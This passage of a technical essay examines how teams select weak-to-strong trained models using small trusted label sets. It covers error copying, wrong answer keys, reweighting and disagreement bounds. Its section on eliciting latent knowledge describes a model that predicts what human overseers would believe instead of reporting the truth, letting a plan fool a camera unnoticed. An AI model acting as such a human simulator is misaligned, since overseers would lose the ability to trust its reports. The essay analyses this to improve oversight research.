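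| **Hard for experts** | There is no trusted label, but most candidates are probably right, so the choice matters less. | There is no trusted label and candidates differ, so a bad choice can cost the most. |

A team can tell which of its trusted items are hard for the model by counting how many candidates get each one right. If all 300 candidates mark a solution correctly, that solution doesn't help the team choose between them. A trusted set of 200 items, for example, may therefore contain only 40 that distinguish any of the candidates.

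Collecting more items that experts find easy and the model finds hard would reduce the noise, but these items may test the wrong skill. The rolling-ball question separates models, but nobody knows whether the models that get it right are also better at checking advanced proofs. Hard items can also become easy as models improve. Diamond questions, for example, separate small students but hardly separate the strongest models.

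The main reason to hope that a strong student can outdo its supervisor is that some items are hard for experts but easy for the model. If a candidate has learned to copy the supervisor's errors on these items, the team can no longer assume it gets them right, and has no trusted labels to detect the copying.

### Trusted labels that are wrong

All of this assumes that the labels in the trusted set are correct. None of the filters removes an item on which experts are confident, unanimous and wrong, which can happen even with simple material. In a review of nine benchmarks, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found many answer keys that treat constant-rate depreciation or percentage growth as linear, although both are exponential. Two experts who made the same mistake would agree with each other and with the key.

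Hard benchmarks can have far more errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, in the version of 12 June. That left 338 problems.

The error rate was about the same at every level of difficulty. Epoch AI changed or removed 19 of the 50 research-level problems in the top tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers (43%). But it removed seven of those 19 and only five of those 128. The correction therefore removed a larger share of the hardest problems, as the filters on a trusted set would.

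Answer keys that are wrong at random, like a weak supervisor's random mistakes, narrow the gaps between candidates' scores but don't change their order. The gaps narrow less when answers are open-ended, because a candidate is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident. If 30% of such keys were wrong, candidates that are 80% and 70% accurate would score about 56% and 49%.

An audit of medical questions found nearly this pattern (*From Small to Large*, 2026). An AI model checked the answer keys of 612 questions, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key the model had rejected. The model's objections held up for 125 questions. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models tested by two or three points and left their order unchanged, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead. No clinicians took part, so the error count is provisional.

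The ranking of candidates is less reliable when some of them share the experts' mistakes. This happens easily with yes-or-no labels, because a candidate that gets an item wrong must give the same answer as an expert who got it wrong. Suppose that experts confidently mislabeled ten of 200 trusted items. A candidate with the same misconceptions gets credit for those ten, so it starts five percentage points ahead of one that answers them correctly. The better candidate may be unable to make up that gap when most candidates score above 90%.

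Land and Bikel found a reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, that seems to have benefited from wrong labels. It ranks highly on the benchmark RewardBench 2. On preference questions that their method identified as mislabelled, it agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen related data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The results can't show which, but either way a team that trusted those labels would have overrated the model.

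The obvious remedy is to recheck items where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. The medical audit had 94 questions on which none of the twelve models matched the key and at least eight chose the same other answer. The audit upheld the objection to the key for 59 of them. But models can share misconceptions, and the medical auditor was itself a language model. A team that deletes every such item without asking an expert to recheck it will also delete the cases where the key was right and all the team's candidate models were wrong.

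## Why might easy items favour the wrong configuration?

Easy items can favour the wrong configuration through imprecision or bias. Nearly every configuration gets nearly every easy item right, so a few lucky answers can decide which one scores highest. The comparison is biased when a trait that raises scores on easy items does harm on hard ones. Asking experts to label more easy items, the usual remedy for an uncertain comparison, reduces imprecision, but if the set is biased, it only makes the team more confident in the wrong configuration.

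### Too few disagreements near the ceiling

Statisticians measure how much an item reveals about a test-taker's ability by its information. This is the square of the rate at which the expected score rises with ability, divided by the variance of the score. Under the Rasch model, if p is the chance of a correct answer, the rate and the variance both equal p(1 − p), so

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

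An item provides the most information, 0.25, when a candidate answers it correctly half the time. An item the candidate answers correctly 98% of the time provides 0.0196, about one thirteenth as much. Information adds up across items, so a larger set can make up for easier items.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
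| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

By this measure, 200 trusted items that a candidate gets right 98% of the time are worth about 16 items that it gets right half the time.

When a team compares two candidates, only the items on which exactly one of them is right affect which scores higher. Suppose the Rasch model holds and the candidates' errors are independent once their abilities are fixed. If the better candidate's ability is higher by d, the odds that it is the one that is right on such an item are e^d to 1, whatever the item's difficulty. A candidate that is one unit better is therefore the one that is right on 73% of these items, whether they are easy or hard, and difficulty affects only how often such items occur.

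On 200 items of difficulty 1.5, the two configurations with abilities of 2 and 1 would disagree about 106 times, and the better one would be right in about 78 of those cases. On 200 items of difficulty −3, they would disagree only about five times. With five disagreements, the worse configuration scores higher about one time in eight. Choosing it would mean 24 points lower accuracy on the harder items.

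With 2,000 items of difficulty −3, the two configurations would disagree on about 49, and the worse one would almost never lead. The team would need even more items to compare 300 candidates. But as long as a single ability determines performance on every item, enough easy items will reveal the right order.

### A second trait, copying the supervisor

Candidates trained on a weak supervisor's labels can also differ in how closely they copy it. Suppose the supervisor is right on 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. Configuration B reproduces the supervisor's answers exactly, while configuration A has learned the task itself but makes a few mistakes of its own.

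| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 98% | 60% |
| Configuration A | 96% | 80% |
| Configuration B (copies the supervisor) | 98% | 60% |

Choosing by easy accuracy selects B, with a regret of 20 points. To see what chance contributes, suppose the team has 300 easy items and A and B never get the same one wrong. A is wrong on 4% and B on 2%, so exactly one of them is right on 6% of the items, or about 18. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

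√((0.06 − 0.02²) / 300) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. B's true lead is 2 points, so the comparison is shaky, and A would come out ahead by luck about 6% of the time. With 3,000 items the standard error falls to about 0.45 points, and A almost never wins. With unlimited items, B wins every time. The extra labels have made the team's choice slightly worse on average, because they have removed the lucky accidents that sometimes led it to A.

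A formula for yes-or-no tasks shows where the bias comes from. Let s be the supervisor's accuracy, r the share of its correct labels that a candidate agrees with, and w the share of its wrong labels that the candidate copies. Then

candidate's accuracy = s·r + (1 − s)(1 − w)

Copying all of the supervisor's errors instead of none lowers a candidate's accuracy by 1 − s, which is 2 points on the easy items and 40 points on the hard ones. Easy accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on r, while hard accuracy also depends heavily on w.

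B wins on easy items only because the supervisor is more accurate than A on them. If the supervisor were right on just 85% of the easy items, B would score 85%, and the team would correctly choose A. A model with half a billion parameters probably mismarks many simple maths solutions, so the team could use experts' marks on those solutions to detect a student that had copied it. The danger is greater when the supervisors are people. If the same people label the training data and the trusted set, the trusted set consists of items they judge well, and a candidate that copies them will score almost perfectly.

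Bias also requires that the candidates differ in how much they copy their teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for why a student doesn't absorb all of these errors. The student may have greater capacity, it may stop training early, or it may train with heavier or different regularization, meaning restrictions that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. The candidates are likely to differ because regularization and stopping time are among the settings the team is choosing.

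### Reporting the truth or predicting what people would say

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more general form of this worry. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond using plans too complicated for people to follow. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To catch this, the developers add a reporter, a part that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

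Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the prediction model represents about the room into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person. Training on easy scenes, where the person would be right, therefore doesn't favour the translator, and a trusted validation set of such scenes can't distinguish the two.

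In this pure form, the translator and the simulator tie on easy items, but any small disturbance can break the tie in the wrong direction. Any item that the experts mislabel favours the simulator, as Christiano and colleagues point out for training labels. The translator also falls behind if it makes a few mistakes of its own on easy items, as configuration A does.

The team could try to break the tie with items that would fool most people but whose answers somebody knows. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to deceive others, then using the operator's labels. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these items wrong, but one that simulates the best possible human reasoning, checking for every trick a person might think of, would get them right. This second reporter would still miss a plan that relies on physics no human understands.

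A preference for simple reporters might also help, since the translator needs only a kind of dictionary while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the prediction model's representation of the world becomes more complicated, so the simulator could eventually be simpler.

All this describes a worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible situation where it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. They don't claim that failure is likely, and even find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the prediction model has already inferred what is happening.

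The worst case depends on several assumptions. The model must be able to predict what people would say about hard items, including their mistakes. It must also have the right answer internally, because otherwise its error is just a lack of knowledge. And training must produce the simulator even though the translator fits the data equally well. One counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reply to proposed solutions, applies when the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. The simulator may not have that advantage in a model that already has the answer in an accessible form.

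For selection among configurations, we must also assume that the candidates include both kinds. If all 300 candidates simulate people, the chosen model will be bad on hard items, but the regret will be zero.

### How much strong students copy

Burns and colleagues cite the human simulator as a reason to measure copying directly. They recorded agreement, the share of test items on which the student and its supervisor give the same answer. With plain imitation, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy must include copied errors.

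The researchers then separated the items the supervisor got right from those it got wrong. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on the items the supervisors got wrong. This was surprising, because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels they are trained on, including the errors. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess puzzles and in reward modelling. Small models' errors therefore seem hard for larger models to learn, at least with the limited fine-tuning data in these experiments.

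This is good evidence against the idea that a stronger student automatically becomes a better copy of its supervisor. It doesn't settle which configuration to choose, because a team usually compares versions of the same student, not students of different sizes. The confidence loss results are closer to that case. The loss considerably reduced the students' agreement with the supervisor, mainly because they copied fewer of its errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's true accuracy. With two possible labels, this happens exactly when the student copies fewer than half the supervisor's errors.

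The training method can therefore change the copying rate w greatly while the student stays the same. Accuracy on easy items may barely change as a result. Suppose a new method cuts w from 0.8 to 0.4 but also lowers r, the agreement with correct labels, by one percentage point. With the supervisor from the earlier example, the method raises accuracy on hard items by 15.4 points but lowers it on easy items by about 0.2 points. A team with an easy set large enough to detect this drop would reject the method.

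The agreement results are not enough to determine whether this happened in the experiments, because Burns and colleagues divided the items by whether the supervisor was right, not by whether experts would find them easy. But the results show that copying differs between configurations, which the bias requires.

### Are people easier to copy than small models?

Burns and colleagues warn that their own setup may understate how common copying will be. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models' mistakes. A student with human supervisors might therefore learn much more easily to give the supervisors' answers.

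To test whether it matters how easily a student can copy its supervisor's errors, the researchers varied the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. In one experiment, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on a set of science questions. When the supervisor was a probe that used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce its answers and did little better than the supervisor. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

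A further experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. The student could then match the training labels just by reading the prompt.

| Method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The students ended up almost no better than their supervisors on average, although the confidence loss still produced clear gains on several tasks. The setup is deliberately extreme, since real supervisors don't write their opinion next to each test question, but it shows that the encouraging results depend on errors being hard to copy. It also suggests that regret needn't rise steadily as copying gets easier. Choosing the wrong method makes no difference on tasks where both end up copying the supervisor, but it could reduce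 performance a lot on tasks where the confidence loss still helps.

More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how other people's opinions affect the answers researchers get from a language model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, then added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, picked at random. Most of the prompting and probing methods they tried for finding the correct solution lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when this cue was present. With extra punctuation instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and a change of tense usually made a difference of less than 2 points.

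One of their methods resembles choosing a configuration on easy items. It starts with 128 or 256 candidate probes and gives more weight to those that better separate true from false statements in an easy labelled set, where each statement is about which of two numbers is larger. The combined probes, including those weighted this way, were more robust to some distracting features but didn't solve the problem reliably. This is not surprising, because the number comparisons include no character with an opinion, so a probe's score on them can't show how it will respond when somebody in the prompt endorses the wrong answer.

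Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and the character's opinion is not a training label, so their results are only indirect evidence about students that copy supervisors. But the results do support the idea that human opinions are prominent enough in a language model to compete with the truth.

Models can learn human mistakes when trained to. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated examples of reasoning errors and trained language models on them to imitate school students with particular misconceptions. The trained models predicted the students' wrong answers more accurately. Because the training explicitly asked for the errors, the result shows that a model can represent such misconceptions, but not that it would adopt them from ordinary weak labels.

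*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used people as weak supervisors on a task where pretrained models are much better than humans. Five annotators got 60% of a sample of test items right. A method that used none of their labels reached 80%, as high as with true labels, while prompting the model with the human labels did worse. A 20-point gap between human supervisors and what a model can do, as on the hard items in the example of A and B, is therefore realistic. The experiment is weaker evidence of copying, because only 53.8% of the human labels used for prompting were correct, and labels that poor might not have conveyed the task at all.

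### Which errors a student inherits

How much a student copies from its supervisor depends on how much their knowledge overlaps, as well as on how often the supervisor is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of weak and strong models on 15 language tasks, measuring how similar the models in each pair were before weak-to-strong training. It attributes the gains from training to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. A student that knows little beyond what its supervisor knows is less able to counter the supervisor's errors.

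In some simplified theoretical models, students copy their teachers selectively. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student in a linear regression model directly copies its teacher's error on the parts of the task it learns, but strongly dampens that error elsewhere. In a more hopeful case, from Moniri and Hassani's *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student can learn easy features from its teacher and get the hard ones, which the teacher can't capture, from its own pretraining. Such a student would agree with its teacher on easy items without copying it on hard ones, so a high score on easy items wouldn't be a reason for suspicion.

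Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which weak supervisors a given student should learn from, whereas the team in the maths example has one supervisor and must choose among students. But their analysis starts from a formula that applies to both choices. It covers students that fit a linear function of fixed features and measures performance by average squared error. In the simplest case,

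student's error = floor + inherited error

The floor is the error that would remain even with perfect labels, because the student's features can't fully represent them. The inherited error is the part of the supervisor's error that those features can represent, and the student filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, weak supervisors that all have an average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending only on which part of the supervisors' error the student can represent.

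The formula implies that, among students with the same supervisor, adding features lowers a student's floor but lets it inherit more of the supervisor's error. On easy items the supervisor makes few errors, so there is little to inherit and the floor largely determines which student looks best. On hard items the inherited error can matter much more. This describes a trusted set only roughly, because the formula holds for averages over all inputs and may not hold for the easy ones alone.

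Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't enough to choose supervisors. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different true answers. Each situation requires a different weighting of the supervisors, so any rule that uses no true labels must do badly in at least one. Clean labels can solve this problem, and the number needed depends on how much about the supervisors' errors is still unknown, not on the size of the student's representation. This supports using trusted labels for selection. But the theory assumes squared error and a linear student, so it doesn't cover ordinary nonlinear fine-tuning, and the experiments are all synthetic.

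It also assumes that the clean labels come from the same distribution as the inputs the student will receive in use. Even when they do, Li and Cai show that regret can persist in rare regions that the labelled sample misses. If a region contains a share p of the inputs, the chance that n randomly drawn labels all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a region with 1% of the inputs, this is about 13% with 200 labels and 0.004% with 1,000. If the experts cannot label any of the items in a region, the trusted set will miss it however many labels they supply.

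## Can reweighting make up for the missing hard items?

A team can give more weight to the kinds of items that its experts rarely label, just as a pollster with too few young people in a sample can count each young respondent more heavily when estimating the national vote. This works if those items are rare in the trusted set, but not if they are missing from it, because then there is nothing to reweight.

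### Weighting items by how rare they are

Reweighting assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs differs between the trusted set and actual use, while the correct label for a given input stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) uses weights to correct for this shift when fitting a model. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) applies the same weights to validation scores.

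Let p(x) be the share of item x in the trusted set and q(x) its share in use. Let c(x) be 1 if a candidate gets the item right and 0 if it doesn't. Each trusted item gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The average weighted score over the trusted distribution is then

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · c(x) = Σ q(x) · c(x)

which is the candidate's accuracy in use. The two p(x) terms cancel only if p(x) is above zero, so the method also needs overlap: every kind of item met in use must have some chance of being in the trusted set. The lecture slides of Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, give the same two conditions for correcting a biased sample, an unchanged labelling function and overlap. The proof by Sugiyama and colleagues works for any training method and any measure of error, but it assumes that the weights are finite and known.

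Suppose the team's model will have to mark maths solutions from three groups that anyone can recognise, such as textbook levels. Experts can vouch for their marks on nine in ten easy solutions, three in ten medium ones and no hard ones. The experts work through a representative pool until they have 300 trusted items.

| Group | Share in use | Chance of a trusted label | Trusted items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
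| Easy | 50% | 0.9 | 250 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.3 | 50 | 1.8 |
| Hard | 20% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The easy group makes up 250/300 = 83.3% of the trusted set but only 50% of use, so each easy item counts for 0.5/0.833 = 0.6 of an item. Each medium item counts for 1.8. The weights can change which candidate wins:

| Candidate | Easy group | Medium group | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
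| A | 96% | 70% | 91.7% | 86.25% |
| B | 92% | 80% | 90% | 87.5% |

Weighting changes the team's choice from A to B, which is better on the easy and medium groups combined in their actual proportions.

The weighted scores are divided by the total weight, 250 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.8 = 240, so they describe only the first two groups, not the hard one. Dividing by 300, as in the formula, gives A an accuracy of 69%, which is what it would score in use if it got every hard item wrong. The same calculation for A's mistakes gives an error rate of 11%, which is what A's error rate would be in use if it got every hard item right.

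*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) notes that the weights average exactly 1 when there is overlap. Here they average 240/300 = 0.8, and the missing 0.2 is the hard group's share of use. A team that can estimate the weights well can therefore look for missing groups without any labels.

Reweighting doesn't help if the team cares only about the hard group. The target distribution then contains no easy or medium items, so every trusted item gets a weight of zero.

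A flexible enough model can make weights unnecessary in training. If the model can represent the true chance of each label for every input, the same parameters are best whichever inputs are common. Tian (2024) derives this point, which goes back to Shimodaira, in *Lecture 3*. But the model also has to be tuned, and *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* points out that the validation scores used for tuning are still biased without weights. Which imperfect candidate is best depends on which items occur, as with A and B.

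### What the weights cost

A weighted score is noisier than an unweighted one because it relies heavily on a few items. If all items are equally noisy, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

items. This is the effective sample size. In the example it is 240² / (250 × 0.6² + 50 × 1.8²) = 57,600/252, or about 229, so correcting the mix costs the equivalent of 71 labels.

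Weighting increases the standard error by more than the drop in effective sample size alone would, because the medium items have the largest weights and a candidate's results on them are the least certain. The standard error of A's score rises from about 1.5 percentage points without weights to about 2.6 with them. Based on the effective sample size alone, it would rise only to 1.7.

If the experts could vouch for only 3% of the medium solutions, a trusted set of 300 would contain about six medium solutions, each with a weight of about 15. The effective sample size, n_eff, would be about 40. In general, when the weights average 1, n_eff is roughly n divided by one plus the variance of the weights. Cortes and colleagues express that variance in terms of the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

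A small effective sample can still be enough if the candidates differ a lot. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to a curve, using 150 noisy points centred on 1, and tested it on points centred on 2, where training points were scarce. Their 11 candidates differed in how strongly the fitting procedure favoured the training points most like the test points. By the formula above, the effective sample size was only about ten. Over 1,000 repetitions, the candidates chosen by ordinary cross-validation had an average test error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for weighted cross-validation and 0.069 for oracle selection. In a similar classification task, the error rates were 13.2% for ordinary cross-validation, 10.8% for weighted and 9.0% for oracle selection.

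The gains were much smaller on real data. The researchers classified brain recordings from five people, whose signals had changed between the training session and the test session. The weighted version chose a better candidate than ordinary cross-validation on three of 14 datasets and tied on the other 11. None of the three gains exceeded 1.3 percentage points, which is less than two trials in a test session of 112. Sugiyama and colleagues also warn that an unbiased score doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the score still varies from sample to sample.

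Reweighting can fail even when there is overlap, meaning that every input has some chance of appearing in the labelled sample. Cortes and colleagues describe inputs that follow a bell curve ten times as wide in use as in the labelled sample. The few labelled points far from the centre get such large weights that they determine the result. In a simulation where the labelled data were 0.3 times as spread out as the data in use, choosing a linear classifier by its weighted error still gave an error near 50% with 5,000 labelled points. At 0.75 times, the error fell quickly as the sample grew.

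The same paper gives an error bound that holds for all candidates at once. With 300 candidates and the trusted set above, a candidate's error on the easy and medium groups could exceed its weighted estimate by up to 32 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 300 perfectly representative items instead, the bound would still be 26 points. Most of its width therefore comes from having so few labels for so many candidates, and it is far too wide to separate A from B.

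Practitioners often limit the effect of large weights by capping them, or by flattening all the weights, which means raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits Shimodaira with flattening. Both methods make the score steadier but bring back some of the original bias. In the maths example, capping the weights at 1 would put A ahead again, by 89.5% to 89%, and taking their square roots would also put A ahead. Cortes and colleagues found no benefit from capping in their simulation, where performance got worse once they capped the largest 1% of weights. They expect capping to help less when the large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation errors.

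### Estimating the weights

When items don't come in groups with known shares, the team has to estimate the weights from the items themselves. It can train a classifier to tell trusted items from items met in use, which doesn't require knowing the items' answers. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, the odds it gives that an item came from use are that item's weight. In the maths example, 300 items from use would include about 90 medium ones, compared with 50 in the trusted set. A good classifier would put the odds for a medium item at 90 to 50, which gives the correct weight of 1.8.

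*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on image recognition models that had labels for one kind of image and had to work on another. In one task, the labelled images were computer renderings and the target images were photographs. The candidates differed in learning rate and one or two other hyperparameters. The table gives the chosen model's accuracy on the target images, averaged over classes or tasks.

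| How the researchers chose | Renderings to photos (VisDA) | Office objects (Office-31) | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted labels | 66.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% |
| Weights from a fixed network's features | 54.7% | 83.7% | not tested |
| Weights from each candidate's own features | 72.4% | 87.8% | 94.2% |
| True target labels (oracle) | 72.6% | 88.2% | 94.5% |

Bad weights can make model selection worse than using no weights. On VisDA, the model chosen using weights based on a standard pretrained network's features was almost 12 points less accurate than the one chosen without weights. You et al. attribute this to the large gap between renderings and photographs in those features, which makes the weights unstable.

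Their own method, in the third row, came within half a point of oracle selection on all three benchmarks. It calculates the weights from each candidate's internal features, and the training methods they tested mostly aim to make those features similar for the two kinds of image. It also corrects for chance variation in the sample. If the weights should average 1 but average 1.1 in a sample, the method adjusts the score according to how errors and weights vary together. The correction raised accuracy on VisDA from 70.2% to 72.4%, but it relies on overlap. In the maths example, the weights average 0.8 even in a typical sample, so a correction towards 1 would treat the missing hard group as chance variation.

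You et al. argue that overlap is plausible in the learned features even where it fails for the raw images. This is the most promising reply to the problem of missing hard items, since a hard proof and an easy one might look similar inside the model. But the derivation then needs a stronger covariate shift assumption, that a candidate is equally likely to be right on trusted items and on items in use *when their features match*. A student that misses a subtle gap in a proof may represent the faulty proof much like a simple correct one. The weights would be finite, and the student's success on the simple proof would count as evidence about its performance on the faulty one.

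The paper includes a small example of this mistake. In one test, the labelled images covered 31 classes and the target images only 10 of them, so images from the other 21 classes should have received low weights. Desktop computers got a high weight although the target contained none, because the model often confused them with laptops and monitors, which the target did contain. The method otherwise did well, again coming close to oracle selection, but the labelled classes in this test included all the target classes, whereas the trusted set in the maths example lacks a group that the target contains.

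Sugiyama and colleagues call their setting "weak" extrapolation because it involves regions with few labelled points, not regions with none.

### What remains without overlap

Without trusted hard items, a candidate's accuracy on the hard group could be anything from 0% to 100%. Given the scores above, A's accuracy in use lies between 69% and 89%, and B's between 70% and 90%. These ranges are almost useless for choosing between the two. But A and B will give the same answer to many hard items, and on those items they are either both right or both wrong.

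This leads to a bound that needs no labels. On any set of items,

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = share where only A is right − share where only B is right

because the items on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out. If only one candidate is right, their answers must differ. Neither share on the right-hand side can therefore exceed D, the share of items on which the two candidates disagree, and so

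|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ D

If A and B give different answers on 15% of hard items, their accuracies on hard items differ by at most 15 percentage points. The team can measure this disagreement rate, D, by running both candidates on unlabelled hard items, which are usually plentiful. With 2,000 items, the standard error of a 15% disagreement rate is about 0.8 points.

The bound is much tighter than the separate ranges. B's lead of 1.25 points on the easy and medium groups is worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 point over all items in use. The hard group can shift the comparison by at most 0.2 × 15 = 3 points either way, so the truth lies between a lead of 2 points for A and a lead of 4 points for B. If the two candidates differed on less than 5% of hard items, B would be better overall whatever the correct answers were. (These figures leave out sampling error, which is considerable with only 50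 medium items.)

For a team that cares only about the hard group, the bound limits the possible regret but doesn't identify the better candidate. In a yes-or-no task, whenever two candidates disagree, exactly one is right. If B is right in a share s of the disagreements, its lead is D(2s − 1), which is the full 15 points if B is always right and zero if it is right half the time. The team can't determine s from the unlabelled items.

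The team can still choose the candidate with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose that on hard items A and B differ 15% of the time, B and C 20%, and A and C 30%. B's accuracy can be at most 20 points below the best candidate's, while A's or C's could be 30 points below. In a yes-or-no task, no single choice has a better worst-case guarantee, because any candidate's answers might all be correct. However, the rule does not account for which candidate is likely to be right, so it would select a model that copies most of the supervisor's errors if that model had the smallest maximum disagreement with the other candidates.

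### When confidence depends on the answer

The example so far assumes that, within each group, the experts' willingness to vouch for a mark doesn't depend on what the mark is. This is unlikely in checking mathematics, because an expert who finds a flaw in a solution can be certain that it's wrong, while an expert who finds no flaw may have missed one.

Suppose that half of the medium solutions are flawed, and that experts vouch for their mark on 50% of the flawed ones but only 10% of the correct ones. The overall chance of a trusted label is still 0.3, but five in six of the trusted medium solutions are now flawed. Suppose also that A gets 70% of the medium group right because it marks too many correct solutions as flawed, while B is equally accurate on both kinds of solution.

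| Candidate | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | True accuracy on medium group | Accuracy on trusted medium items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 83.3% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The trusted items now favour A in both groups. Reweighting the groups gives A 91.25% and B 87.5%, so it no longer corrects the choice. It can't remove the bias within the medium group because it gives every medium item the same weight, whether the solution is flawed or correct.

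This is no longer covariate shift, because the chance that a solution is flawed, given what the team uses to calculate the weights, is one half in use but five sixths in the trusted set. The label for a given text is the same in both, since the text determines whether the solution is correct. But to make use of that, the team would need a separate weight for each text, and the weight would depend on how likely experts are to vouch for that solution, which depends on whether it's flawed.

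If the team knew the two rates of 50% and 10%, it could fix the estimate by giving flawed medium solutions a weight of 1.08 and correct ones a weight of 5.4. The effective sample size would fall to about 151, and a large part of the result would depend on about eight correct solutions. But learning the rates requires knowing how many of the solutions that experts declined to mark were flawed.

*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers a closely related problem in which only positive cases receive labels. For example, a sick patient gets a diagnosis only after seeing a doctor, and whether they see one depends on their income and the severity of their symptoms. Methods for this problem often use the probability that a positive case with given attributes gets a label. For the maths team, the positive cases would be flawed solutions.

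In the extreme case, experts find definite flaws in some hard solutions but can never confirm that one is correct. The hard group then has trusted items and a finite weight, so a check for overlap by difficulty detects no gap. But those items are all flawed solutions, so a candidate that rejected every hard solution would score 100% on them.

### What the selective-labels literature can offer

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in loan and bail decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company had repayment data only for applicants whom loan officers had approved. It could check the AI's decision to reject someone the officers had approved, but not its decision to approve someone they had turned down, because that person never received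 a loan. D'Amour credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with naming this the selective labels problem in 2017.

Weighting often fails here too. Loan officers may act on impressions that nobody records, such as how an applicant behaved in an interview, so two applicants with the same file can have different chances of approval for reasons connected to repayment. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often don't work even if the data record everything the experts knew. If experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no labelled examples of it to weight.

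Several remedies use differences between decision-makers. D'Amour reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues compare the AI with the human decision system that approves the most cases, because that system's records contain the most outcomes. D'Amour also explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which combines the records of two human-run systems in a randomised trial. This method assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the decision about that person, not on who or what made it or on decisions about other people. Even with this assumption, the method can give only a range for an AI that has never made real decisions.

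That range is the disagreement bound applied to the cases without outcomes. Suppose officers refuse 10% of applicants whom the AI would approve, and wrongly approving costs as much as wrongly refusing. These applicants add 10 points to the AI's error rate if they would all default, and 10 points to the officers' error rate if they would all repay. The difference between the two error rates is therefore uncertain by 20 points.

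When experts decide consistently, the 2018 work instead adds their decisions to the data as though they were labels. This makes sense if consistency is a sign that the experts are right. In the maths example, it would mean marking a hard solution as correct because no expert had found a flaw. If experts tend to miss the same flaws, the added labels would reward any student that misses them too.

Loans also differ from proofs in where the label comes from. A borrower repays or defaults regardless of what the loan officer thought, so a lenient officer who approves risky applicants produces true labels for them. When a bolder expert vouches for a difficult proof, the label is still only that expert's opinion. Recruiting experts with different thresholds therefore helps a maths team only if the bolder ones are also more able, or if some later event, such as a computer check, independently shows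 whether the proof is correct.

### What would justify extrapolation

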